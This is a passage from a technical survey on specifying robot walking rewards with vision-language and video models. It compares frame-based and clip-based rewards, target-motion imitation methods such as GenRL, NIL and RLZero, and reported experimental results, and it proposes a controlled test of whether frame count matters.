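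More recent progress models improve on this but still need the task to have an end. *Yuheng* (2026) reports that training on t/T makes models too optimistic about robots that have stalled or are undoing their work. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) includes demonstrations with mistakes, so that estimated progress can fall as well as rise, but it still sets progress to 0 at the start and 1 on completion. *Robometer* (2026) found that estimated progress tended to stall when the instruction was simply to make coffee, but rose consistently when the instruction gave detailed steps, even when the robot had to move away from an object temporarily.

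*RoboReward* (2026) uses a less detailed measure, a single progress score from 1 to 5 at the end of an episode. The best of 22 models, one the researchers had trained for this task, was off by 0.665 points on average, slightly ahead of GPT-5 mini at 0.691. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a survey of the field, says a progress model must infer "how far the execution remains from the goal".

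A designer can give walking an endpoint by changing the instruction to "walk ten metres". The agent is then halfway to the goal after five metres, provided the camera can show the distance.

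## Scoring clips and imitating target motions

An instruction to walk, with no distance given, needs either a reward that scores clips or a target motion to imitate. Under either method, a robot can get less reward for standing still, but how much less depends on the details.

### Scoring every window around a frame

For walking, Luo, He and colleagues used Video-TADPoLe, a version of their method with a video generator. The generator, AnimateDiff, adds a module trained on videos to Stable Diffusion. The reward works as follows:

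1. The program takes a window of n consecutive frames and adds different random noise to each one.
2. The model predicts the noise in all n frames together, once with the prompt and once without it.
3. For each frame, the program computes the same alignment and reconstruction terms as for a still image.
4. The window moves along by one frame, and the process repeats.

Each frame therefore appears in n windows, last in one and first in another. The program rewards an action by applying the image version's formula to the frame the action produced and averaging the result over these windows.

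With windows of n = 4 frames, frame 10 belongs to windows 7–10, 8–11, 9–12 and 10–13. Its reward depends on all seven frames from 7 to 13, so a good action at frame 10 can receive a lower reward because of what the robot does in the next three frames.

The video model needs more noise than the image model because each frame has its own noise. A part of the body that is hidden in one frame may be clear in the next, and the model can copy it from there without using the prompt. Luo, He and colleagues raised the noise level to between 500 and 600 to make copying harder.

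They compared this with a more direct reward from ViCLIP, a video version of CLIP, which scored eight frames at a time against the prompt. The scores below come from the simulator's hand-written walking rewards, averaged over five runs. The last column shows the scores of agents trained directly on those rewards.

| Prompt | ViCLIP clip reward | Video-TADPoLe | Hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|
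| "a person walking" | 25.5 | 145.6 | 275.1 |
| "a dog walking" | 14.7 | 60.2 | 280.1 |

Video-TADPoLe outscored ViCLIP on both bodies by much more than the variation between runs, but reached only about half of the achievable score on the humanoid and about a fifth on the dog.

The ViCLIP humanoid took steps, but sideways and with a lopsided posture. Most of the 25 raters still accepted it as "a person walking". The ViCLIP dog moved into one pose and stayed there, which is the behaviour a single-frame reward encourages, even though the dog's reward came from clips.

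The comparison somewhat favours Video-TADPoLe. Luo, He and colleagues tried windows of 1, 2, 4 and 8 frames and reported the best one for each task, which was 4 for the dog, while ViCLIP always used 8. They also chose the weights on the two reward terms, 2000 for alignment and 200 for reconstruction, by how well the humanoid stood and walked. They therefore used the hand-written reward to help select the settings, though never to train the agents.

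Windows of eight frames did consistently worse. The agents still learned a coherent motion and repeated it, but their poses matched the prompt less well. A longer window gives the model more neighbouring frames to copy from, which might explain part of the decline.

### Sensitivity to scaling

How the program rescaled the two reward terms also affected walking much more than standing. Luo, He and colleagues tried five ways of rescaling them, with three runs each. The standing agents used the image version of the method.

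| Rescaling | Humanoid standing | Humanoid walking | Dog walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symlog, which compresses large values | 267.2 | 226.3 | 81.2 |
| None | 239.7 | 4.6 | 35.3 |
| Symexp, which exaggerates large values | 241.5 | 3.7 | 9.5 |
| Stretching to between −1 and 1 | 256.8 | 61.3 | 6.2 |
| Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation | 236.6 | 134.7 | 5.1 |

The choice of weights had a similar effect. Swapping them, so that alignment had a weight of 200 and reconstruction 2000, lowered the standing score only from 262.2 to 249.8, but lowered the walking score from 226.3 to 2.7. The researchers picked the weights for symlog and used them for all five rescalings, so the other four might do better with weights picked for them.

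Poses should be less sensitive to stretching or compressing the score, because this doesn't change which frame scores highest, so the best pose to hold stays the same. But it can change whether a gait's average is higher than the score for standing still. Suppose the clips in a gait alternately score 1 and 5, and a clip of a motionless robot scores 2.8. Walking averages 3, so it beats standing still. If the program replaces each score x with ln(1 + x), walking averages 1.24 and standing still scores 1.34, so standing still is now better. In the experiment, compression instead gave the best walking, but the example shows that the scale of a score is part of the specification of a gait.

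The humanoid's 226.3 is also hard to reconcile with the 145.6 in the main comparison, which used the same prompt and weights. The five runs in that comparison had a standard deviation of 48.2, so no three of them could average more than about 185. The higher figure must come from other runs or a different way of scoring them, and the size of the gap suggests that a few runs don't measure this method very precisely.

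### Why a clip reward can still favour freezing

Let F be a model's score for a clip of k frames. If a robot freezes in pose x, every frame in its clips soon shows x, and it receives F(x, x, …, x) at each step. Over a long episode, freezing scores higher than walking if the robot can hold a pose x for which F(x, x, …, x) is higher than the average score of the clips in its gait.

Under a single-frame reward, a gait can't score higher than its own best pose held still, if the robot can hold that pose. A clip reward removes this limit because F can score a motionless clip below every moving one, but the formula doesn't guarantee that it will. Suppose walking clips average 0.28. Walking then earns more than freezing mid-stride if eight copies of that frame score 0.26, but less if they score 0.29. How F scores the frozen clip relative to the walking ones depends on what the model learned from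 its training videos.

Contrastive training may do little to teach a video-language model to distinguish movement from a still pose. If only one video in a batch shows a dog, the model can match it to "a dog walking" by recognising the dog, without detecting whether its legs move. Training videos also rarely consist of one repeated frame, so a frozen robot is an unusual input.

Short windows make the problem worse. Eight consecutive frames of the Gymnasium humanoid cover only about a tenth of a stride. The robot barely changes its pose, so a walking clip and a frozen one look almost the same. A model whose scores vary smoothly with its input will therefore score them almost the same. The extra reward for moving is then so small that a slightly better-looking pose can outweigh it.

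The dog trained with ViCLIP may have held a pose because frozen clips scored higher than walking ones. But a four-legged robot may fall many times before it learns to walk, so training could also have settled on a stable pose early and stayed there. A designer could distinguish between these explanations without any training by having ViCLIP score a clip of a dog walking well and a second clip that repeats one frame of the first, then comparing the scores.

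If the model is the problem, another option is to adapt it to the robot. *Solving New Tasks by Adapting Internet Video Knowledge* (Luo, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of doing this with AnimateDiff. The least demanding teaches the model what the robot looks like from a few captioned still images and leaves the motion module alone, so all its knowledge of movement still comes from general video. Direct fine-tuning updates the motion module with captioned videos from the robot's own environment. A third approach leaves the large model unchanged, trains a small video model on such videos, and combines the two models' noise predictions. The version that uses the small model to adjust the large one's predictions worked consistently across robotic tasks, even with poor-quality demonstrations. All but the still-image approach need videos of the robot acting.

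### Turning clip scores into scores for states

Rendering and scoring clips throughout training is slow, so MVR, a method by Luo, Zhang and colleagues, renders only one episode in nine, each time from one of four camera angles. ViCLIP scores 64-frame clips against the prompt. A small network then learns from comparisons between pairs of clips to score each robot state s directly, giving it a relevance f(s).

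Let ψ and ψ′ be the ViCLIP scores of two clips, and let f̄ and f̄′ be the average relevance of the states in each. Two formulas give the probability that the first clip fits the prompt better, one based on the videos and the other on the states:

P_video = σ(ψ − ψ′)

P_state = σ(f̄ − f̄′)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability and gives ½ at zero. Training minimises

−P_video log P_state − (1 − P_video) log(1 − P_state)

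This is smallest when the two probabilities are equal, which means that the two clips' average relevances differ by as much as their ViCLIP scores do. If the clips score 0.30 and 0.20, both probabilities should be σ(0.10), or about 0.525.

A second training term reduces the effect of any one camera viewpoint. The network represents each state as a list of numbers, and the term makes the averages of these lists over two clips about as similar as ViCLIP's embeddings of the two videos.

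The average relevance of 64 states doesn't depend on their order, so the network can learn about movement only from what each state contains. If a state includes velocities, the network can score a swinging leg higher than the same leg at rest, but it can't distinguish the two from joint angles alone. Luo, Zhang and colleagues also tried a weighted average, in which another network sets each state's weight. This helped with standing and sitting but made running worse and much less consistent, which they attribute to the weighting network receiving only one state at a time.

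The last step turns relevance into a reward. MVR keeps the ten sequences with the highest video scores so far as a reference set, and compares the current state s with states s′ from that set:

r_VLM(s) = average over s′ of log σ(f(s) − f(s′))

r(s) = r_task(s) + w r_VLM(s)

The weight w is 0.01, 0.1 or 0.5, depending on the task. The formula is based on the idea that a good policy should have the same average relevance as the best behaviour seen so far. Comparing the two averages requires knowing everything the policy does, so the researchers use a lower bound that they can evaluate one state at a time.

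As the agent comes to resemble the reference set, r_VLM's pull toward more relevant states weakens but doesn't disappear. The paper says that r_VLM approaches zero, which would leave the task reward in control, but when f(s) equals f(s′), the term is log ½, or about −0.69. That constant is harmless in an episode of fixed length, but the slope at that point is still 0.5, compared with at most 0.88 when the agent is far behind.

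Luo, Zhang and colleagues found that in successful episodes of the harder sitting task, the average size of the term over the last 100 steps was about 23% of its value early in training. Relevance lies between −1 and 1, which limits the term to about 2.13, so the final average was at most about 0.49. By the formula, a value below 0.69 means that these final states were more relevant than the average reference state. That makes sense for sitting, where the robot ends up in the right pose and stays there. The result is little evidence of whether the influence would fade during a run, where every stride includes both more and less relevant states.

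Because r_VLM rises with f(s), the best policy under this term alone would be to hold the most relevant state. A robot can't hold a state that includes a forward velocity, so whether freezing is possible again depends on the velocities. In practice, agents trained without the task reward scored less than 10 out of a possible 1,000 on all four tasks tested, including standing. MVR therefore uses the sentence to improve a reward that already specifies running at a certain speed, rather than to replace that reward.

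### A target that moves

A target motion prevents freezing in a different way. Suppose the agent has to match frame 1 of a video at step 1, frame 2 at step 2, and so on. Even if the program compares only single frames, a frozen robot matches the video at just one moment of each stride. The reward depends on time, like the periodic rewards for two-legged robots, so the program doesn't need to recognise walking.

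Albaba, Li and colleagues (2025), in *NIL*, train robots to walk in roughly this way. They give a video generator a picture of the robot in its starting position and a prompt saying that the robot is walking and the camera follows it. The reward at each moment then has three parts:

- A video encoder turns the last eight frames of the generated video and the last eight frames of the robot into embeddings, and the reward falls as the distance between them grows.
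- The program cuts out the robot's silhouette in both current frames and divides the area where the silhouettes overlap by the total area they cover.
- A set of penalties discourages large torques, jerky actions, fast joint movements, sliding feet and a tilting torso, with a small bonus for keeping a foot off the ground for longer.

The generated video has fewer frames per second than the simulation, so several simulation steps share each video frame and its reward. Albaba and colleagues report that their walking humanoids outperformed agents trained on recordings of human movement.

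Scoring against a fixed clock penalizes a correct gait that is out of phase with the video. For illustration, suppose a stride has four phases, and two frames have a similarity of 1 if they show the same phase, 0.8 if they are one phase apart and 0.6 if they are two apart. A robot that walks in time with the video averages 1, while a frozen robot averages (1 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.8)/4 = 0.8. A robot that walks perfectly but a quarter of a stride late is always one phase away, so it also averages 0.8. If it is half a stride late, it is always two phases away and averages 0.6, which is lower than the frozen robot's score.

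NIL reduces this risk by starting the video from the robot's own first frame. That works less well if the robot first has to get into position. *GenRL* (Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that is lying on the ground when it is told to run. The target motion lasts only eight frames, and the robot needs longer than that to stand up.

GenRL's targets come from a world model, a neural network that learns to predict what the agent will see next. Researchers train it on recordings of the agent, without captions. The world model compresses each frame into a short description, or latent state, and two more networks link these latent states to a video-language model called InternVideo2:

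- The connector takes InternVideo2's embedding of an eight-frame clip and reconstructs the latent states of the eight frames. It learns this from the agent's recordings.
- The aligner corrects for the fact that text embeddings and video embeddings lie in somewhat different regions of the shared space. It learns to move noisy versions of a video embedding back toward the original, and then does the same for text, so this also needs no captions.

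InternVideo2, the aligner and the connector turn a sentence into a sequence of eight latent states. The agent trains inside the world model, and its reward at each step is the cosine similarity between projections of its predicted latent state and the target state for that step.

GenRL slides the eight target states along the agent's imagined trajectory to find the starting point where they match best. It compares every step before that point with the first target state, and the steps from that point on with the target states in order. Suppose the target motion is running, the robot imagines 13 steps, and the best match starts at step 6. The robot gets credit in steps 1 to 5 for resembling the first target state, and in steps 6 to 13 for resembling target states 1 to 8. It can therefore take time to stand up and still match the target motion.

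This flexibility also lets a robot hold the first target pose for a while, then perform the eight-step movement, and still get nearly full reward throughout. This may not matter much in practice, because such a delay would be hard to time with a policy that chooses its actions from the current state alone. The target also doesn't specify how to get from the eighth state back to the first, which a robot has to do repeatedly to keep running.

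GenRL's target sequences often drift slightly even when the prompt describes something static, which is the opposite problem to freezing. Mazzaglia and colleagues think this drift is why other methods sometimes did better on static kitchen tasks. They could have used a single target state for static prompts but preferred to treat all prompts alike. Using a single state would also require a person or program to decide first whether each prompt describes a pose or a motion.

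The target can only contain movements that the world model has learned to represent. Mazzaglia and colleagues found that complex tasks needed some recordings of skilled behaviour, and their datasets for several robots included recordings of agents learning to run. They also had to word the prompts carefully. For the four-legged robot they wrote "spider running fast" because InternVideo2 is biased toward human actions, and words such as "fast" and "clean" helped to select one style of walking from several. But a designer can turn the latent states back into pictures and check the target before training begins, as with a single target frame.

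### Matching the states without their order

RLZero, by Sikchi and colleagues, uses GenRL's video generator but imitates the result differently. It generates a video of about 32 frames from the sentence. For each frame, it searches the agent's recorded experience for the real frame that looks most similar, taking the preceding frames into account. Each recorded frame is stored with the robot's state, including joint positions and velocities, so the search turns the video into a list of real states.

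The final step finds a policy that visits those states as often as the list does. Let ρ_π(s) be the share of time a policy spends in state s, ρ_E(s) the share of the list made up of s, and ρ(s) the share of s in the recorded experience. The KL divergence, written D, measures the difference between two distributions and is zero only when they are identical. It splits into two parts:

D(ρ_π, ρ_E) = −(average of log(ρ_E/ρ) over the states that π visits) + D(ρ_π, ρ)

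The first part is the negative of an ordinary reward. The reward for a state is log(ρ_E/ρ), which is high if the state is common in the target and rare in the recordings. The second part penalizes behavior that differs from the recordings.

RLZero doesn't train a new policy to minimise this. It uses a behaviour foundation model, which has already learned many policies from the recordings and can return a nearly optimal one for any reward that its features can express. If φ(s) is the model's list of features for state s, and the reward is ρ_E/ρ without the logarithm, the code for the right policy is

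z = average of φ(s) over the target states

This takes about 25 seconds for each new sentence, most of it spent on the image search, whereas GenRL needs three to five hours of training per sentence.

Like a sum of frame scores, this average doesn't depend on the order of the states. So if the states contained only positions, RLZero couldn't distinguish a robot walking forwards from one walking backwards, or from one that holds each pose in turn for the same share of the time.

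Including velocities in the state restores most of the information about order. When the left leg is level with the right, it is swinging forward in a forward walk, swinging backward in a backward walk, and still in a held pose, so the three behaviours have different state distributions. Position and velocity together also largely determine the next position, so a robot that visits the right states will usually visit them in the right order.

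Comparing distributions of positions and velocities works only over short stretches of time. Suppose the instruction is to wave and then bow, and the robot stands upright before and after each action. Bowing first produces the same positions and velocities equally often, so comparing distributions cannot distinguish the two orders. A repetitive gait doesn't have this problem, because each stride is much like the others.

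Sikchi and colleagues argue that imitation is safer than a reward from a vision-language model because an agent can exploit such a reward, whereas only one distribution matches the target exactly. That holds for the full divergence, but RLZero drops the second part, on the grounds that the behaviour foundation model can only produce behaviour similar to its recordings anyway. Without that part, the objective is again a reward for being in particular states. Suppose the target spends half its time in state A and half in B, while the recordings contain A 10% of the time and B 20%. The ratio of target to recorded frequency is 5 for A and 2.5 for B, so the agent gets the highest reward by staying in A, although an even split minimises the full divergence. If the state includes velocities, a robot can't stay in a mid-stride state. But if the target mixes poses the robot can hold, dropping the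 second part could favour one of them.

The failures that Sikchi and colleagues describe happen earlier, in the video or the search. The generator is small, with 43 million parameters, and sensitive to wording. It didn't produce a usable video of a stick figure raising a hand while standing in place, or of a two-legged walker kicking. The search sometimes matched features of the background instead of the robot. It also confused body parts that look alike. The walker's head is nearly the same width as its legs, and the search sometimes returned a state with the two swapped. A person can see all of these failures in the generated video and the matched frames before the robot does anything.

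### Window, phase and judge

These methods differ in how long a span of motion they score, how they align the agent with the target motion, and how much they depend on a model's ability to interpret movement.

| Method | Frames considered together | Alignment in time | What the vision model has to get right |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViCLIP clip reward | 8 | Not needed | Walking clips must score above frozen ones |
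| Video-TADPoLe | 1, 2, 4 or 8 per window | Not needed | The prompt must help the model predict noise in walking clips more than in frozen ones |
| MVR | 64 | Not needed | Better clips must score above worse ones |
| NIL | 8, from a longer video | Fixed clock | The generated video must show the right motion |
| GenRL | 8 | Slides the target to the best match | The eight target states must show the right motion |
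| RLZero | About 4 for the search, from a video of about 32 | Ignores order, apart from velocities | The video and the matched frames must be right |

Only MVR uses clips long enough to cover roughly a whole stride. At 0.015 seconds per frame, its 64 frames last nearly a second, although an encoder that takes eight frames could use only one in every eight of them. At the same rate, Video-TADPoLe's best window for the dog would last about a twentieth of a second, which is enough to show which way a leg is moving but not whether the other leg moves next. These durations are only a guide because other simulators use different step lengths.

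Clip scores don't require aligning the agent's motion with a reference in time, because walking should score well in any phase. But the scoring model is used throughout training, so the agent can find behaviour that the model scores wrongly. With a target motion, the model converts the sentence into a motion once, before training. A bad target still produces bad behaviour, but a designer can check it before training, and the agent can't make it worse by searching for odd inputs. The agent can still exploit the similarity measure, for example by matching the target's silhouette with its limbs in the wrong places.

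Either way, the method is limited by how well the model recognises movement. Mazzaglia and colleagues counted forward and backward flips as equally correct when they asked for a flip, because InternVideo2 struggled to distinguish the two. A longer window or better alignment wouldn't fix this, since the target itself could show a flip in either direction.

### Targets made of joint angles

Newer work on humanoids often uses no images. A text-to-motion model, trained on human movement with descriptions, turns the sentence into whole-body positions over time, and a separate controller tracks them. The target includes timing, and the changes between frames give velocities, so neither has to be estimated from pixels.

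This depends on labelled recordings of movement, which are much scarcer than captioned images. *ADAPT* (2026) uses AMASS, a collection of recorded human motion, together with labels that describe what the person is doing in each frame. The researchers fit the recordings to the body of the Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid robot, have a controller perform them in simulation, and keep only the ones it can follow. A frame labelled "walking" was recorded while someone was walking, so the label describes the surrounding movement as well as the pose.

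*Movens-Zero* (2026) generates motions for the same robot from text, video or audio. The researchers score the motions on how well they match the text and how accurately the robot can track them. Both scores matter because a motion can match the text perfectly and still make the robot fall over. The system had the best result on 12 of 14 measures in one benchmark. *Plan, Don't Pose* (2026) targets long sequences of different motions, where the order of the parts matters.

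*QuadFM* (2026) connects the generator and the controller more closely by training them together for four-legged robots. The generator produces a motion, the controller trains on it for 100 steps, and the result helps adjust the generator. Over time, the generator should learn to produce motions that the robot can perform.

Memmesheimer and Behnke (2026), in *Sample, Simulate, Select*, get a similar benefit without training anything. They draw several motions for each prompt from an existing generator, have an existing controller attempt all of them in simulation, and keep the one it performs best. With eight candidates and two ways of fitting human motion to the robot, at least one attempt succeeded for 95.0% of prompts. They then ran 177 selected motions on a real G1, and the robot was still standing at the end of every one.

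Memmesheimer and Behnke select a motion based only on how well the controller follows it. If one of eight candidates for "a person walking" barely moved, it would probably be the easiest to follow, so they would select it. They score how well the performed motion fits the text in a separate step, and a designer who wants the robot to walk would need to use that score in the selection too.

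## Experiments that compare still and moving tasks

If single frames are the problem, a single-frame reward should do about as well as a clip reward on standing and much worse on walking. Testing this requires trying both kinds of reward on both kinds of task, with the same robot and learning algorithm. Few experiments come close. Luo, He and colleagues trained their humanoid to stand with CLIP and to walk with ViCLIP, but not to walk with CLIP. LIV was the only single-frame model they used for both tasks. The robot trained with LIV scored 11 on standing, compared with 288 with the hand-written reward, and less than 1 on walking. Since it couldn't stand under LIV's reward, its failure to walk is little evidence that single frames are the problem.

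### Standing and walking under both rewards

The GenRL experiments come closest to a controlled comparison. Mazzaglia and colleagues also tested several simpler methods, including WM-CLIP, which learns inside the same world model as GenRL but has no target motion. A small network predicts the vision-language embedding of each imagined state, and the reward is the similarity between that embedding and the embedding of the sentence. The researchers trained WM-CLIP with SigLIP, an image model that encodes the current frame, and again with InternVideo2, the eight-frame video model that GenRL uses.

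In the rescaled results, 0 is the score of a random policy and 1 is the score of an expert. For the walker, a simple two-legged robot, a random policy scores 30 points for running and the expert scores 770. A rescaled score of 0.70 is therefore about 548 points, and 0.05 is about 67.

| Task | Single-frame reward | Clip reward |
|---|---|---|
| Walker, standing | 1.01 | 0.94 |
| Quadruped, standing | 0.97 | 0.97 |
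| Stickman, standing | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Walker, walking | 0.21 | 0.91 |
| Quadruped, walking | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| Stickman, walking | 0.23 | 0.65 |
| Walker, running | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Quadruped, running | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Stickman, running | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| Cheetah, running | 0.00 | 0.56 |

The clip reward did better on all seven walking and running tasks and on none of the standing tasks. Each figure is an average of ten runs, with a standard error of 0.05 or less, so these results are unlikely to be due to chance.

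The agents learned from fixed recordings, which included other agents learning the same tasks. They didn't have to discover a gait by themselves, so the low scores don't just reflect a failure to find one by chance. A walker that scores 0.05 on running isn't running, but the score doesn't show what it did instead. It might have frozen in mid-stride, fallen over or shuffled about.

### Frames or models?

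The comparison changes the model as well as the number of frames. SigLIP and InternVideo2 were trained on different data, and Mazzaglia and colleagues worded their prompts to suit InternVideo2, although they found that most of the wording changes also helped SigLIP.

InternVideo2 seems to be better at some things that have nothing to do with gaits, though not at everything, since it did no better on standing. In four kitchen tasks, a robot arm had to open a microwave, switch on a light, turn on a burner and slide a cabinet open. A single frame can show each of these results, yet WM-CLIP averaged 0.71 with the clip reward and 0.03 with the single-frame reward. Whatever makes InternVideo2 better at these tasks could also explain some of the clip reward's lead on walking. The kitchen results might instead be due to a clip of a door swinging open scoring well before the door is fully open, which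 would make the task easier to learn.

Changing only the image model can also make a large difference. WM-CLIP's score on the sliding cabinet rose from 0.00 to 0.67 (standard error 0.27) when LIV replaced SigLIP. Both models score single frames, so a gap as large as those on walking can appear without any change in the number of frames.

Using several frames might lower scores on a still task, since GenRL's targets for static prompts were "often slightly in motion". GenRL scored 0.46 on the light, where the best alternative scored 0.59, and 0.62 on the burner, where the best alternative scored 0.78. Neither gap reaches two standard errors, and on the burner the better method also used a clip reward. GenRL was within 0.01 of the best result on all three standing tasks, so the motion in its targets seems to have lowered its scores only slightly.

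### When the algorithm changes the answer

Mazzaglia and colleagues tried the same two rewards with three other learning algorithms. TD3 looks for the actions with the highest estimated return. TD3+BC and IQL are more conservative and stay closer to the actions in the recordings. These are the average scores for each group of tasks, with the single-frame reward first and the clip reward second:

| Algorithm | Standing (3 tasks) | Walking and running (7 tasks) | Kitchen (4 tasks) |
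|---|---|---|---|
| WM-CLIP | 0.90, 0.74 | 0.20, 0.67 | 0.03, 0.71 |
| TD3 | 0.55, 0.57 | 0.14, 0.39 | 0.17, 0.33 |
| TD3+BC | 0.71, 0.51 | 0.27, 0.26 | 0.13, 0.01 |
| IQL | 0.56, 0.54 | 0.32, 0.33 | 0.11, 0.03 |

TD3 shows a weaker version of the WM-CLIP result. With the two conservative algorithms, the clip reward has no advantage on walking and running, and on cheetah running IQL scored much higher with single frames than with clips (0.41 against 0.15). Because these algorithms mostly copy recorded actions, a better reward may change their behaviour less. Neither got much above half the expert's score on any gait, which also leaves little room for a difference to appear.

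The strongest contrary evidence comes from Sikchi and colleagues, who tested clip rewards as an alternative to RLZero. They again used SigLIP and InternVideo2, with TD3 and IQL, on 25 prompts such as "walk like a human", "headstand" and "lie still". For each prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4o compared a video of a baseline policy, trained with TD3 and the image reward, with a video of another policy and chose the one that fitted the prompt better. TD3 with the clip reward won 40% of its comparisons, and IQL with the clip reward won 44.8%.

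Ten of the prompts describe a pose, or standing or lying still, and the other 15 describe a movement. Counting the wins separately gives:

| Policy compared with the baseline | Still prompts | Moving prompts | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3, clip reward | 44% | 37% | 40% |
| IQL, clip reward | 32% | 53% | 44.8% |
| IQL, image reward | 38% | 60% | 51.2% |

IQL did much better on movement than on poses with both the clip reward and the image reward, and it won more often with the image reward on both kinds of prompt. The pattern therefore seems to come from the algorithm, so it doesn't clearly support the central claim. TD3 with the clip reward is the only combination that differs from the baseline in the reward alone, and it did slightly worse on movement than on poses. It won 11 of 30 comparisons on the six prompts that ask for some form of walking, running, strutting or crawling.

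GPT-4o's preferences probably don't fully explain the image reward's advantage. Sikchi and colleagues also measured how closely each policy matched the states in a video generated from the prompt, and the image reward again did better, by 114.5 to 87.8 with TD3 and by 149.0 to 118.8 with IQL.

The recordings may explain more, because those for the walker, cheetah and quadruped came entirely from random exploration, whereas the GenRL recordings included agents trained to walk and run. If the recordings contain no good walking, an agent trained only on them may not learn to walk under any reward, and GPT-4o would then have to choose between two poor attempts. This would help explain why TD3 improved from 0.14 to 0.88 on walker walking in the GenRL experiments, but won only three comparisons out of five on "walk like a human" here. The image reward also encoded stacks of three frames rather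 than single frames, which may have given it some information about motion.

### Adding scores to a task reward

In the MVR experiments, Luo, Zhang and colleagues instead added the scores to a hand-written reward for each task. The maximum return is 1,000.

| Task | Task reward alone | With image scores | With MVR's clip-based scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 577 | 729 | 919 |
| Sitting, easier | 822 | 294 | 861 |
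| Sitting, harder | 512 | 323 | 757 |
| Balancing, easier | 257 | 654 | 300 |
| Balancing, harder | 92 | 107 | 96 |
| Walking | 511 | 535 | 927 |
| Running | 648 | 15 | 749 |
| Walking on stairs | 283 | 45 | 209 |
| Walking on slopes | 515 | 163 | 735 |

Image scores lowered the average return on the four moving tasks from 489 to 190, but on the five still tasks only from 452 to 421. These averages roughly fit the central claim, but the individual tasks fit it less well. Returns fell on both sitting tasks, although sitting has an obvious final pose. The largest gain was on the easier balancing task, where the robot stands on a tilting board and must keep adjusting its posture.

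With three runs per task, the table is stronger evidence that image scores can hurt performance than that they help with poses. The rise on standing from 577 to 729 could easily be chance, because the standard deviation with the task reward alone was 371. The losses on running, stairs, slopes and easier sitting all exceed three standard errors. FuRL, which also uses image scores, did badly on every task in the same benchmark, scoring 30 on standing and 13 on running.

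The walking, stairs and slopes tasks also shared one prompt, "a humanoid robot walking". Adding scores for how well images matched that prompt made almost no difference on flat ground but removed most of the return on stairs and slopes. The harm must depend on something besides the prompt, such as the difficulty of the task or the terrain's appearance in the images.

Running shows the most dramatic drop, from 648 to 15, but probably not because freezing was the best policy. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps, the robot lost about 0.63 points a step. The largest weight that Luo, Zhang and colleagues list for the added scores is 0.5, so frames of the robot frozen would have to score about 1.27 higher than frames of it running to make up for that loss. Image-text scores for different poses usually differ by a few hundredths. Unless the researchers rescaled the scores, running well was still the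 better policy, and the image scores must have disrupted training in some other way.

One possible cause is that the agent, as in MVR, received a network's estimates of CLIP's scores and may have exploited the network's errors. Small differences in the estimated scores could also have a large influence early in training, when the robot falls over quickly and earns almost no task reward.

MVR's clip-based scores improved three of the four moving tasks and all five still tasks, so their benefit isn't specific to motion. The benefit also depends on the learning algorithm. With the main algorithm, TQC, MVR raised the return on standing by 342 points and on running by 101. With SAC, the return on standing rose by 122 and on running fell by 19. With Simba, the return on standing fell by 92 and on running rose by 77.

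### How far the results agree

These experiments differ in nearly everything that could affect the outcome:

| | Mazzaglia and colleagues | Luo, Zhang and colleagues | Sikchi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image model | SigLIP | CLIP | SigLIP |
| Video model | InternVideo2 | ViCLIP | InternVideo2 |
| Source of experience | Recordings, some from trained agents | The agent's own practice | Recordings, mostly random exploration |
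| Hand-written task reward | Only for evaluation | Part of the training reward | None |
| Runs per task | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| Measure of success | Hand-written reward | Hand-written reward | GPT-4o's choice between two videos |

The best-supported conclusion is that single-frame scores are a poor way to specify a gait. In the GenRL experiments with a single-frame reward, the best walking or running score from any of the four algorithms was 0.48, while two of the three robots stood about as well as an expert. The results from Sikchi and colleagues don't contradict this, because an image reward can do better than the alternatives in a comparison without producing a good walk.

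The evidence that clip rewards solve the problem is weaker. They worked well with some algorithms and recordings and made no difference with others. None of these experiments shows that the number of frames is the cause, because each one also changes the model.

### Changing only the frames

A decisive test would use one video-language model throughout and change only what goes into it. With InternVideo2, the agent could learn from one of three rewards:

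- **Ordered:** the model scores the last eight frames in their correct order.
- **Repeated:** the model scores eight copies of the current frame.
- **Shuffled:** the model scores the last eight frames in random order.

The repeated version gives a true single-frame reward while using the same model, training data and prompt as the ordered version. If the central claim is right, the two should do equally well on standing, and the ordered version should do better on walking. If they do equally well on walking too, the gap in the GenRL results came from the choice of model. If the shuffled version teaches walking as well as the ordered version does, the model is responding to the variety of poses in a clip and not to the direction of movement.

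A single number can summarise the comparison. Let O and R be the scores with ordered and repeated frames:

D = (O_walk − R_walk) − (O_stand − R_stand)

Subtracting the gap on standing from the gap on the moving task removes any advantage that applies equally to both. In the GenRL results for the walker, with SigLIP in place of the repeated frames, D is (0.91 − 0.21) − (0.94 − 1.01) = 0.77. Repeating the test with one model would show how much of that 0.77 remains.

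The model might score clips of repeated frames badly whatever they show, because such clips are unusual. The standing task checks for this. If the robot can't learn to stand from repeated frames, its failure to walk proves little. A designer could also compare ViCLIP with ViT-L-14, the CLIP model it came from. Luo, Zhang and colleagues compared ViCLIP with a different, larger CLIP model.

Luo, He and colleagues came close to running this test when they varied the window length for Video-TADPoLe. But their main results include only the best window for each walking task, and they have no matching results for a pose.

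The test should include at least two learning algorithms, and if the agents learn from recordings, those recordings should contain good examples of every task. It would also be worth repeating the test with a model adapted to the robot. Luo, Zeng and colleagues collected 20 demonstrations each of the dog and the humanoid walking for this kind of adaptation. If the ordered frames help only after adaptation, the original model's unfamiliarity with simulated bodies was hiding their benefit.

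The experiments would need a manageable amount of compute, at most 900 GPU-hours if WM-CLIP took as long to train as GenRL, which takes at most five hours per policy. That total covers 180 policies, with ten runs for each combination of three rewards, two robots and three tasks (standing, walking and running).

Detecting smaller effects takes more runs. MVR's gain on running was about 101 points. Given the spread between runs, an experiment would need about 30 runs with each reward to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain that size. At four hours a run, that is about 240 GPU-hours for one task.

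## Measuring motion directly and asking a judge

A designer can also reward walking by measuring physical quantities such as speed, or by showing a judge two clips of the robot and asking which is better. Neither method requires matching the walk to a picture or a target motion.

### Paying for speed

A simulator knows the robot's speed at every step. *Unlock Reliable Skill Inference for Quadruped Adaptive Behavior by Skill Graph* (2023) gives a typical speed reward for a four-legged robot:

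r = exp(−(v − v\*)² / 0.25)

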